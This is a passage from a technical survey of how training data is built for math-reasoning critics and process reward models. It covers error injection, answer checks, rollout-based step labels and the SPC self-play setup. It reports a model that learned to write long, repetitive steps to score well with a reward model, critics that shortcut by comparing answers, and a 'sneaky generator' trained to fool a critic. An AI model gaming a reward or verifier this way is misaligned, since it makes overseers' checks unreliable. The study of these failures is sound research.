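The evidence on position looks contradictory at first. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* found the worst damage at the final step, but Jia and Mu found that errors a quarter of the way through propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for those three quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues likewise found early changes more harmful. These findings are compatible if the final step is a special case. An error there leaves almost no room for a repair, while among errors that do leave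 room, an early one has more steps built on it. (Long solutions also tend to belong to hard problems, which exaggerates the effect of position.)

Finally, recovery depends on whose mistake it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

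A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual training sets for these models, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the median counts of such words are 30 and 170. So the models without reasoning training could often have fixed these errors, but their training data contained few examples of corrections.

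### Training models to recover

Some researchers train models to repair errors by starting them from a flawed solution and rewarding a correct final answer. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, did this with Qwen3-4B on competition problems. One flawed start gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, with the fraction upside down. After training on a mixture of clean and flawed starts, the model solved 24 of 100 problems with a flawed start, while a version trained only on clean problems solved 19. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both versions solved 41% of the clean test problems.

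Li and colleagues got a much larger effect. One model plays two roles. As the "polluter", it rewrites part of a correct solution and earns a reward if the continuation fails. As the "agent", it continues the solution and earns a reward for the right answer. At first the agent almost never succeeds, so it has few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore show the model the original and corrupted passages side by side, have it write a short repair, and train it to produce that repair when it sees only the corrupted passage.

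Across four models, recovery on GSM8K started at 12–15%. Training with the final-answer reward alone raised it to 34–44%, and adding the repairs raised it to 96–99%. The models also improved at finding and explaining the first error in a given solution, from 12–18% to 87–95% on one benchmark, so the training did more than teach them to ignore suspicious text.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) uses multiplication and Sudoku to compare how a model corrects synthetic errors with how it corrects its own. The results are less encouraging, because success on inserted errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones.

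Where this training does work, a right final answer becomes a weaker sign that the earlier steps were valid. Suppose half of a set of partial solutions contain an inserted error, and that the sound ones always lead to the right answer. If the model also reaches the right answer from a fraction *r* of the corrupted ones, the share of right-answer solutions that contain an error is

*r* / (1 + *r*).

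For Qwen3-8B, the largest model Li and colleagues trained, *r* rose from 14.7% to 98.7%. The share would rise from 13% to almost 50%, which is what one would guess without looking at the answer. The same recoveries can happen inside rollouts, where they make an invalid step look valid.

### Labeling a repaired solution

A silent repair leaves the first invalid step in place. The solution should also be marked wrong, because it still contains a false statement.

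The correct label is less clear when a solution openly repairs its error. Suppose it says "12 × 8 = 112. Wait, that should be 96" and continues correctly. A process reward model that scores each step as it appears should give the false step a low score. But someone grading the whole solution could reasonably accept it, since the writer has withdrawn the false claim and nothing depends on it. Both labels are correct, and a dataset could record both by marking the first invalid step and noting whether the solution later retracts it.

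The correct label also depends on which text it covers. In the egg problem, the thinking contains the invalid step 3 + 4 = 6, but the answer below it is a complete and valid solution. A critic given only the answer should report no error, while one given both the thinking and the answer should report that step.

A retraction isn't enough to label an error as repaired. In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on 88,900 solutions in which a wrong step is followed by an explicit correction, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. One of the trained models correctly calculates the costs of three kinds of pastry, then wrongly states that its previous step contained a mistake. In another example, the model retracts a false equation while finding the area of a triangle. It then gives a length of 5 as 5√2, derives areas of 25√2 and 50, and answers 25. The answer is correct,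 but the steps after the retraction don't support it.

### Forbidding the repair

The obvious way to prevent these repairs is to tell the model that inserts the error not to fix it. To make the flawed solutions for LEMMA, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a problem, its correct solution and a type of error, and asked it to behave like a careless student. It had to make a plausible mistake of that type, leave it uncorrected and keep reasoning until it reached a wrong answer. Amjith and colleagues also require a wrong answer in their prompt.

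Requiring a wrong final answer makes a final-answer check more useful, because an answer that matches the key shows that the model didn't follow the instruction. But the model then has the right answer and must avoid it, which isn't how mistakes usually happen. If the first error doesn't change the final answer, the model needs a second one to comply. After writing 96 − 24 = 74 in the pencil solution, for example, it would also have to miscount the bags. The first invalid step would still be step 3, but the wrong answer would come from step 4. If the first edit left its step valid, the second error would be the only one, and a label marking the intended step as invalid would be wrong.

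Requiring a wrong final answer also limits which errors the data can cover. A missing case or an unjustified claim often leaves the answer unchanged, so a writer has to avoid such errors or add another that changes it. A critic trained on these solutions would see few errors of this kind, and no solution in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it.

LEMMA avoids some of these problems. Pan and colleagues use types of error that models make on their own, commonly misread questions, misapplied formulas and miscalculations. GPT-4o marks the first wrong step, and the researchers discard everything after it before adding the correction, so the model never trains on the forced ending. Keeping that ending lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 62.4% to 54.0%.

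Cutting the solution at the first error requires locating that error correctly, and GPT-4o's account of an error can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a solution to a shopping problem gives 3 × 16.50 as 165 instead of 49.50. GPT-4o's explanation places the error in the next product, 3 × 22.50 = 67.50, which is correct.

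## What answer checking does to a critic's training data

As an invented example, suppose a team edits 1,000 correct solutions to train a critic. The edit makes a step invalid in 900 of them and is harmless in the other 100. Of the 900 errors, 540 lead to a wrong final answer, while later steps absorb 135 and repair 225.

| | Final answer wrong | Final answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contains an invalid step** | 540 | 360 | 900 |
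| **Every step valid** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

A final-answer check marks 460 of these solutions correct, but 360 of them (78%) contain an invalid step. It is much more reliable when it marks a solution wrong, since all 540 of those contain an invalid step.

In this example, calling every edited solution wrong without checking its answer mislabels only the 100 harmless edits, while the answer check mislabels 360 solutions. The answer check makes fewer mistakes than this simpler rule only when harmless edits outnumber the genuine errors that leave the answer unchanged. In *PRMBench*, human inspectors rejected fewer than 8% of the modifications. Even if every rejected modification was harmless, the answer check would make fewer mistakes only if less than about 9% of the genuine errors left the answer unchanged. That share is usually far higher when a capable model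 writes the ending.

### Using the check as a label or as a filter

A critic also needs sound solutions to learn from, and the 1,000 originals can supply them. If the team uses the answer check to label solutions, it also labels the 460 edited solutions with right answers "correct". A quarter of the resulting 1,460 "correct" examples contain an error. Training on the flawed ones penalizes the critic for objecting to a wrong step such as 96 − 24 = 74.

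The team could instead use the check as a filter, keeping only the 540 solutions with wrong answers and discarding the other 460. Every label would then be right, and the originals would still provide enough sound solutions. But the filter would remove the 40% of errors that answer comparison can't catch, which are the main reason for wanting a critic that reads the steps.

A wrong answer also doesn't show that the inserted step caused it, since a model can follow a harmless edit with a mistake of its own. After the change of units in *Fragile Thoughts*, about 14% of answers were wrong. At that rate, 14 of the 100 harmless edits would pass the filter, each with an error label on a valid step. (The table above sets this number at zero.)

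The same can happen when the model is told to reach a wrong answer. In an example from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the model was told to answer 4. It correctly set up *x* − 3 + 5 = 12 and found *x* = 10, then subtracted 6, which appears nowhere in the problem, to reach 4. A filter that checks the final answer would accept this solution, even if its label placed the error in the valid equation.

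### Solving the problem instead of checking the steps

Whether the team uses the check as a label or as a filter, every "correct" example has the right final answer and every "wrong" example has a wrong one. A critic can therefore get every verdict right by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the steps. If the team had labeled all the edited solutions wrong, this shortcut would give the expected verdict on only 1,540 of the 2,000 examples, so the critic would gain something by reading the steps.

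Asking for the location of the error makes the shortcut harder, but a critic could still compare its own intermediate results with the solution's and mark the first difference. This would find many propagated errors, but it would also reject valid detours, such as doubling both sides of an equation before solving it. Knowing the answer also doesn't guarantee finding the mistake. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes cases in which a model solved a problem correctly and recognized that another solution was wrong, but marked the wrong step as the first error.

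The shortcut can also score very well on a test. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, and nobody inserted errors. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer despite an error in the steps.

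A checker that only compares final answers flags 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and none of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes, is 0.888. The best of the eight models that read the solutions without seeing the reference answer, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844. The checker misses the 24 flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and it can't locate the error in any solution.

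Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models the reference answer, with a warning that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. The share of solutions with wrong answers that the models flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share fell by 8 points, though with so few solutions that could be chance.

Giving seven of the models false answers had a larger effect. When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong answer, the share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had earlier found the exact faulty step unaided, it now passed the solution. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a particular step before the conclusion. The experiment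 shows how readily a model's judgment of the steps follows the answer it takes to be right, but it can't show what training on answer-checked data does, because these models were not critics trained on such data.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* found something similar in mathematics. Three judges read 720 correct solutions, along with versions in which a number in the middle had been changed. They accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. Two of the three rejected many more solutions only when the final answer was wrong. One wrong digit in a long solution might pass for a typing error, but the judges' task was to assess the reasoning. For this kind of error, their verdicts added almost nothing to an answer check.

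### Right answers with invalid steps in ordinary solutions

The 78% in the worked example applies to deliberately corrupted solutions. For ordinary model output, the best-known measurements come from *ProcessBench*. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions to problems from four test sets, written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models divided their work into steps very differently, so the team used another model to reformat the solutions into steps of similar size and removed any whose final answer changed during reformatting.

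They then chose 200 solutions with right answers and 200 with wrong answers for GSM8K, and 500 of each for the other sets. The annotators received reference solutions because they hesitated over steps when they weren't sure how to solve the problem.

| Problems | Solutions with right answers | Of these, with an invalid step | Share | Flawed solutions on which the first three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
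| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 47.8% |

The last column covers all solutions that the annotators marked as flawed in their final labels, including those with wrong answers. It suggests some caution about the harder sets, where errors are more common but harder for annotators to agree on.

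These are natural mistakes by open models from 2024, so the rates can't tell anyone how many inserted errors an answer check will miss. A simple model from Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, helps to connect the two. It extends the earlier formula *r* / (1 + *r*), which assumed that half the solutions were sound, to any share *α* of sound solutions. With *ε* in place of *r* for the chance that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer, the share of right-answer solutions that are flawed is

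*ε*(1 − *α*) / (*α* + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Suppose *ε* is 10%. If 90% of solutions are sound, only about 1% of those with right answers are flawed. If 30% are sound, the figure is 19%, and if 10% are sound, it is 47%. So the rise in the table could happen simply because models produce fewer sound solutions to hard problems, even if flawed solutions to those problems are no more likely to pass the answer check. Deliberate editing has the same effect, but stronger. In the worked example, *α* is 10% and *ε* is 40%, which gives the 78%. An answer check that works well enough on a good model's ordinary output can fail badly on corrupted solutions, because so few of them are valid.

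More recent measurements vary widely with the problems and the standard of proof. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with answer-based rewards. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly, but only 58 of those solutions were sound. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers and no sound solutions. The gap is also large for inequalities, where a model can often guess the best constant without proving anything. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 3 mini found the right answer to 71.5% of such problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed a check of the steps.

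Wang, Yang and colleagues used a more lenient standard in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), where annotators could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Among solutions with correct answers, the share that were flawed still rose with problem difficulty. It also depended on how the model had been trained. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a general Llama model with 70 billion, which tended to skip steps and make unjustified assumptions.

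Newer models still reach right answers through flawed reasoning, though less often. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that a small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The problems were chosen to provoke such failures, so rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

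In the 2026 physics solutions, 24 of the 154 with right answers (16%) contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these by the error's role. Eight were in a line of thought that the model later abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that left the answer correct. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. So for strong models, many of the errors in solutions with right answers may be real but unimportant, and whether a critic should report them depends on the critic's purpose.

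### Discarding solutions when two checks disagree

Some pipelines combine the answer check with a model's scores for the steps, and keep only the solutions on which the two agree. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, did this to train a critic on ordinary solutions by three small models. They compared each final answer with the key and scored every step with a large process reward model. In the flawed solutions they kept, they labeled the first step that scored below 0.8 as the error. The final set had 5,760 solutions, half of them correct.

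The training rewards the critic for finding the error as well as judging the solution correctly. A correct verdict on a flawed solution earns 0.6, and identifying the flawed step earns up to 1 more, so a critic that only compares answers misses most of the reward. But every flawed solution in the set has a wrong final answer, so the critic gets no practice finding errors in solutions with correct answers.

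The worked example shows what this kind of filter would do to corrupted solutions if the PRM flagged 70% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones, whatever the final answer.

| Type of solution | Kept as "wrong" | Kept as "correct" | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 propagated errors | 378 | 0 | 162 |
| 360 absorbed or repaired errors | 0 | 108 | 252 |
| 100 harmless edits | 0 | 90 | 10 |

Of the 198 solutions kept as correct, 108 (55%) contain an error. This is better than 78%, but both checks missed the errors that remain. The filter also drops 252 solutions in which the PRM found an error even though the final answer was correct, and these would have been the most useful examples for teaching a critic to read the steps.

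Ye and colleagues tested a related filter on real solutions. Among 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Claude judged that 26% of the solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning. They ranked the right-answer solutions by PRM score and dropped the lower half, which removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if they had dropped half at random. By these figures, the flawed share of the solutions they kept fell only from 26% to about 18%.

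### Judging a critique by its answer

The same weakness can appear when researchers choose which critiques to train on. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a small model compare a solution with the reference and write a step-by-step critique ending in "True" or "False". They kept the critique if this verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. A critique could pass by giving the right verdict for a bad reason. If a solution contained an absorbed error, the filter would discard a critique that found the error and concluded "False", and keep one that missed it and concluded "True".

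*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCRIT, a method for generating a critic's training data. A 72-billion-parameter model studies a reference solution, then reviews another solution until it finds an error and writes a corrected version. The same model then checks the correction without the reference, and the critique enters the training data only if the model finds no mistake.

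Formally, SCRIT tests the whole correction and not just its answer, but in practice the distinction may be small. Tang and colleagues show that this model tends to approve flawed solutions when it has no reference. The outcome also follows the final answer in both of their published validation examples, where the correction that reaches the right answer passes and the one that ends in a conflicting answer fails.

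A good correction also doesn't prove that the critique identified the faulty step. The model has already seen a correct solution, so it may be able to write another one whichever step it names. In one of the paper's test cases, about a bakery, the model corrected the answer after naming a different step from the human annotator, though Tang and colleagues consider either step defensible. On a problem about handshakes, the model named the same step as the annotator but changed the answer to 22 instead of the correct 12. A rule based on corrections would keep the bakery critique and reject the handshake one.

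The validation does help, though. Without it, some critiques approved every step and then called the last one incorrect because the answer didn't match, so in effect they checked only the answer. In a comparison using 10,000 training examples, leaving out the validation lowered the F1 score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2. This F1 score is high only if a critic does well on both flawed and sound solutions.

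Tang and colleagues also trained a critic on critiques of correct solutions into which they had inserted errors. With 170,000 examples, this critic corrected solutions with 49.0% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for one trained on critiques of ordinary solutions. They attribute the lower accuracy to the inserted errors, which were mostly simple arithmetic mistakes or mixed-up variables. So even perfect labels wouldn't make up for errors that are too easy to spot.

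### The case for checking answers

Even so, the answer check remains common for good reasons. Wang and colleagues note that it is efficient, inexpensive and fully automatic. It also produces the same label every time, given the same key and comparison rules, which isn't true of people or models reading the steps. For the physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues collected labels from physicists and from a debate between two models. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of cases, but on whether the solution contained any error in only 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one about half the time.

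Repeatable labels can still be wrong. The physicists reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. A model produced the answers in SCRIT's training data, and when people checked 100 of them, about 85% were correct. Despite these errors, training with the answers raised the critic's average F1 score for locating errors from 37.8 to 45.0.

Answer-based labels have also trained useful verifiers. Yang and colleagues built one that scores candidate solutions and gives higher-scoring ones more weight in a vote. With 16 solutions per problem, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 55.7% under simple majority voting to 58.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 61.8% to 63.0%. The final answer is the right thing to predict here because the vote is judged only on whether the answer it selects is correct, even if a step behind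 that answer is wrong.

Although a final answer is a crude target, rewarding it can improve the reasoning, at least when the model starts out weak. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model had flawed reasoning in 26% of its right answers before training and 8% after training on answer rewards alone. Adding their filter brought this down to 6%. The figures before and after training come from different samples, so the size of the drop is approximate. Mixing the PRM's scores directly into the reward gave an average accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 49.9% without step scores. The model had learned to write long, repetitive steps, which scored well with the PRM but don't make a final answer match the key.

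## How rollouts are used to label steps

A final-answer check gives one label for a whole solution. To label each step from the same answer key, without anyone having to read the steps, researchers cut the solution off after a step and have a model finish it several times. The model should reach the right answer at least some of the time if the step is sound, and mostly fail if the step is a mistake.

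### From continuations to a label

Labeling step *t* takes four operations:

1. Keep the problem and the first *t* steps, and delete the rest.
2. Have a model, called the completer, continue from there to a final answer *N* times. The sampling is random, so the continuations differ.
3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer and count the matches, *m*.
4. Turn the count into a label.

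The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that match:

soft label = *m* / *N*

The hard label is a yes/no version:

hard label = 1 ("valid") if *m* ≥ 1, and 0 ("invalid") if *m* = 0

The soft label estimates the success rate *V*, the probability that the completer reaches the reference answer from a given partial solution. The hard label records only whether at least one rollout succeeded. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still lists these as the two common choices.

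Suppose an editor changes step 3 of the pencil solution to 96 − 24 = 62 and carries the error forward, so that the teacher fills 6 bags instead of 7. With *N* = 8 and invented counts, the labels might be:

| Cut after | Rollouts that answer 7 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 12 × 8 = 96 | 8 | 1.00 | valid |
| Step 2: a quarter of 96 is 24 | 7 | 0.875 | valid |
| Step 3: 96 − 24 = 62 | 2 | 0.25 | valid |
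| Step 4: 62 pencils fill 6 bags | 0 | 0.00 | invalid |

In two of the rollouts after step 3, the completer redid the subtraction and got 72. Those two rollouts are enough to give step 3 a hard label of "valid", so the hard labels put the first error at step 4. The soft label drops sharply at the right place, but someone still has to decide how low a value counts as an error.

A PRM can learn from either kind of label. For a label *y* and a PRM score *r* between 0 and 1, the usual training loss is

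−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)],

which is smallest when *r* equals *y*. The soft label therefore teaches the PRM to give step 3 a score of 0.25, and the hard label teaches it to give the same step a score of 1. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels on the grounds that they preserve uncertainty, with values near 0 or 1 giving a strong training signal and values near 0.5 a weak one.

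### Math-Shepherd's definition of a good step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Math-Shepherd* to train PRMs without human labels. They defined the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer", deliberately choosing a different target from step-level validity. Their main reason was that reasoning aims to reach a well-founded conclusion, so a step that can lead to one counts as good. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and can judge a position by playing on from it. They also chose this target because estimating potential requires only an answer key.

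Wang, Li and colleagues accept that the definition introduces some noise. It has a more basic problem for a critic, because the step 96 − 24 = 74 in the pencil problem is wrong even though it has excellent potential. The definition better suits their own aims of choosing among finished solutions and rewarding a model during training.

They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and labeled every step using eight rollouts from a 7-billion-parameter completer. This produced about 170,000 labeled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained the verifier on hard labels because these fit easily into ordinary language-model training, and found that using soft labels made no substantial difference to it.

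Wang, Li and colleagues also labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to test the method. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and *N* = 4, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. A simpler rule, which accepts a step if its numbers match those in a reference solution, was right for 75%. The 86% figure has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, and it doesn't directly describe the training data, which came from a much smaller completer and twice as many rollouts. Accuracy also fell when *N* rose above 4, which they attribute to missed errors. GSM8K is also the easier of the two datasets.

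The labels were still good enough to be useful. When a PRM trained on them chose the best of 256 solutions by a Llama model, 93.2% of its choices on GSM8K had the right answer, compared with 91.8% for a scorer trained on final-answer labels and 88.0% for a majority vote. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 44.5%, 40.4% and 39.4%.

### Searching for the first error

Labeling every step is unnecessary if the dataset needs only the first invalid one. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) find that step by binary search, as part of an algorithm called OmegaPRM. They start with a solution that has a wrong answer and cut it in the middle. If at least one rollout from there succeeds, they treat the first half as valid and look for the error in the second half. If none succeeds, they look in the first half. They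 repeat this on the remaining half.

Here is how the search might go on an invented ten-step solution whose first error is at step 7:

| Cut after | Successful rollouts | Steps that could contain the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 4 of 8 | 6 to 10 |
| Step 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 to 8 |
| Step 7 | 0 of 8 | 6 to 7 |
| Step 6 | 3 of 8 | 7 |

Each check roughly halves the range, so the number of checks is about log₂ of the number of steps. A ten-step solution needs at most four, and a hundred-step solution needs seven.

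The search works only if every cut before the first error gives at least one success and every cut after it gives none. Luo and colleagues state this assumption, and either part of it can fail. Suppose a model makes an error at step 3, corrects it at step 5 and makes another at step 9. The cut after step 5 gives some successes, so the search moves to the second half and reports step 9. Or suppose the problem is so hard that all eight rollouts fail after a valid step 5. The search then moves to the first half and reports one of the valid steps there as the first error. It never returns to a half it has discarded, so one misleading check is enough to make the result wrong.

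Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ran rollouts on long solutions that two Qwen3 reasoning models wrote for hard problems. Success rates of zero were common, and a later step sometimes had a higher rate. Some of those zeros were probably bad luck, since each rate came from only a few rollouts. The team therefore looks for the first step from which the success rate never again rises above 10%. In the example with errors at steps 3 and 9, that would be step 9, where the solution became unrecoverable. They distinguish this step from the first one that is wrong in itself. Because their definition depends on what happens later in the solution, they gave up binary search and checked every second step for most of the solution's length.

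Binary search also cannot locate an error when the final answer is right. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the search to label wrong solutions, then adds about 180,000 correct ones with every step marked true. Unless someone reads those solutions, any steps with absorbed or repaired errors are labeled valid.

Luo and colleagues reduce some of these problems by filtering their questions. They ran 32 rollouts on each of 12,000 questions and dropped those the model always or never got right. Rollouts on the hardest questions fail even after valid steps, and rollouts on the easiest succeed even after wrong ones. For the remaining questions, they saved all the rollouts in a tree and searched some of the wrong rollouts for further errors, favoring rollouts that began at a point from which the model usually succeeds. They reason that these mistakes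 were avoidable and so are more useful to learn from.

With the same amount of computing, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labeled examples, compared with 200,000 from labeling every step. Binary search can explain only a small part of this 75-fold gain, because the solutions were cut into about 16 pieces and it needed about 4 checks instead of 16. Most of the rest presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Reuse also means that many examples share the same opening steps, so the set is less varied than you'd expect from its size. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of it.

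Their PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones. In *Math-Shepherd*, the choice made little difference. They also report that the method raised a Gemini model's score on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4%, but most of that gain came from voting over 64 solutions, which reached 67.2% without a PRM.

### What the labels cost

Labeling every step of a ten-step solution with eight rollouts each takes 80 continuations, or 72 if the answer key alone determines the last step's label. Continuations from later steps are shorter. If each completed solution has ten steps, the completer writes 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 steps, as much text as 36 complete solutions. Binary search needs at most 32 continuations for the same solution.

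Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured the saving on 800 wrong solutions that averaged about ten steps:

| Search method | Steps checked | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

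Binary search cut the number of checks by only 38%, because the step-by-step method can stop as soon as it finds an error. That method checked about five steps per solution, compared with three for binary search. The gap would be larger for longer solutions.

Their adaptive version saves more by using fewer rollouts on easy problems. The other two methods always use 48 per step, while this one uses between 16 and 72, stopping once ten have succeeded. It also makes the first cut earlier for hard problems, where Sun and colleagues found that errors tend to come sooner. Labeling 50,000 steps took four A100 graphics processors about 260 hours, or roughly 75 seconds of processor time per label. That is much cheaper than paying several mathematicians to read each solution.

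### Allowing for the difficulty of the problem

When someone has inserted an error on purpose, the team already knows which step was altered and only has to test whether the alteration did any harm. A single success rate is a poor test of this. If all eight rollouts fail after the altered step, the step may be wrong, or the problem may be too hard for the completer. *Athena* (2025) lists problem difficulty, the number of rollouts and the completer's ability among the things that hard labels depend on.

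This happens often on hard problems. Subhnil and colleagues sorted their models' wrong solutions by where success was lost. In the most common type, the success rate was already 10% or less before the first step and never rose above that. Fewer than half of the wrong solutions started with a reasonable chance of success. For the others, a success rate of zero after a step provides almost no information about that step.

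One remedy is to compare the rate after a step with an earlier rate on the same problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, divide the success rate after the step by the rate just before it, and label the step valid if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the pencil example, the ratio for step 2 is 0.875 / 1.00 = 0.875, which passes. The ratio for step 3 is 0.25 / 0.875 = 0.29, which fails, so this rule finds the error that the hard label missed. Sun and colleagues use a similar ratio but divide by the success rate on the bare problem, with a threshold of 0.5. (They also replace the plain count of successes with a measure based on how probable each rollout was.)

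The ratio improved results modestly. On ProcessBench, Zhao and colleagues' model had an average F1 score of 73.2 when trained with hard labels and 75.2 with the ratio. Subtracting the two rates instead of dividing them gave 74.3 at best. The threshold matters as much as the method, since requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered the score to 72.3. A threshold of 0.8 was the best of four on the same benchmark, so the gain may be slightly overstated. However, Zhao and colleagues discarded about half of their solutions because a model judge disagreed with the labels, which may have removed many cases where the labeling rule makes a difference.

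### Comparing an altered step with the original

A corrupted solution allows a closer comparison because the original step still exists. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), a model called the "sneaky generator" rewrites one step of a solution written by another model. The model that wrote the solution then tries to finish it from each version of the step. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one.

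The problem, the answer key, the earlier steps and the completer are the same on both sides, and only the altered step differs. These invented cases compare the rule with a hard label for the altered step alone:

| Case | Successes from original | Successes from altered step | Hard label | Paired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error that ruins the solution | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | invalid | keep |
| Harmless edit, problem too hard for the solver | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | invalid | discard |
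| Harmless edit, manageable problem | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | valid | discard |
| Error that the solver sometimes repairs | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | valid | discard |

In the second case, the hard label is a false alarm. The paired rule avoids it because the comparison shows that the solver was failing anyway. A wrong answer key would also cause failures on both sides of the comparison, so the rule discards those cases too. In the last case, the hard label misses a real error, while the paired rule discards the example instead of mislabeling it.

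Chen and colleagues give the number of continuations only as *N*, which is unfortunate because a rewrite that never succeeds in 16 attempts has passed a much stricter test than one that never succeeds in 4. Whatever the value of *N*, the rule takes a lot of compute. If *N* were 8, testing one rewrite would take 16 continuations. Between 21.5% and 33.6% of rewrites passed, so each accepted pair would require between 48 and 74 continuations on average.

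The choice of problems also affects which steps are accepted. Chen and colleagues first had each solver attempt every problem four times and dropped those it never solved. About 90% of the final data came from problems solved in one or two of the four attempts. A solver that succeeds this rarely from the start will reach 75% only from a point where some of the difficult work is already done. The accepted errors therefore probably come disproportionately from the later, easier parts of solutions.

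### Training a critic on the accepted pairs

The sneaky generator and the critic in *SPC* start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The generator first learns to turn correct steps into incorrect ones from 13,000 examples based on human-labeled steps in an earlier dataset, PRM800K. It chooses one of five types of error, such as a logical error or a misused formula, and then writes the incorrect step. The critic first learns from 21,800 critiques whose verdicts agree with the human labels.

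The two models are then trained against each other. The critic judges a mix of correct steps and rewrites that passed the rollout test. It earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns +1 if the critic misses its error, and −1 if the critic catches it or the rewrite fails the rollout test. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for failed rewrites by leaving them out of the generator's training, only 12.1% of its rewrites passed the test.

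After one round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on games between the two lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. For the second round, Chen and colleagues instead had the new generator play the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They then trained the original critic on these games and those from the first round.

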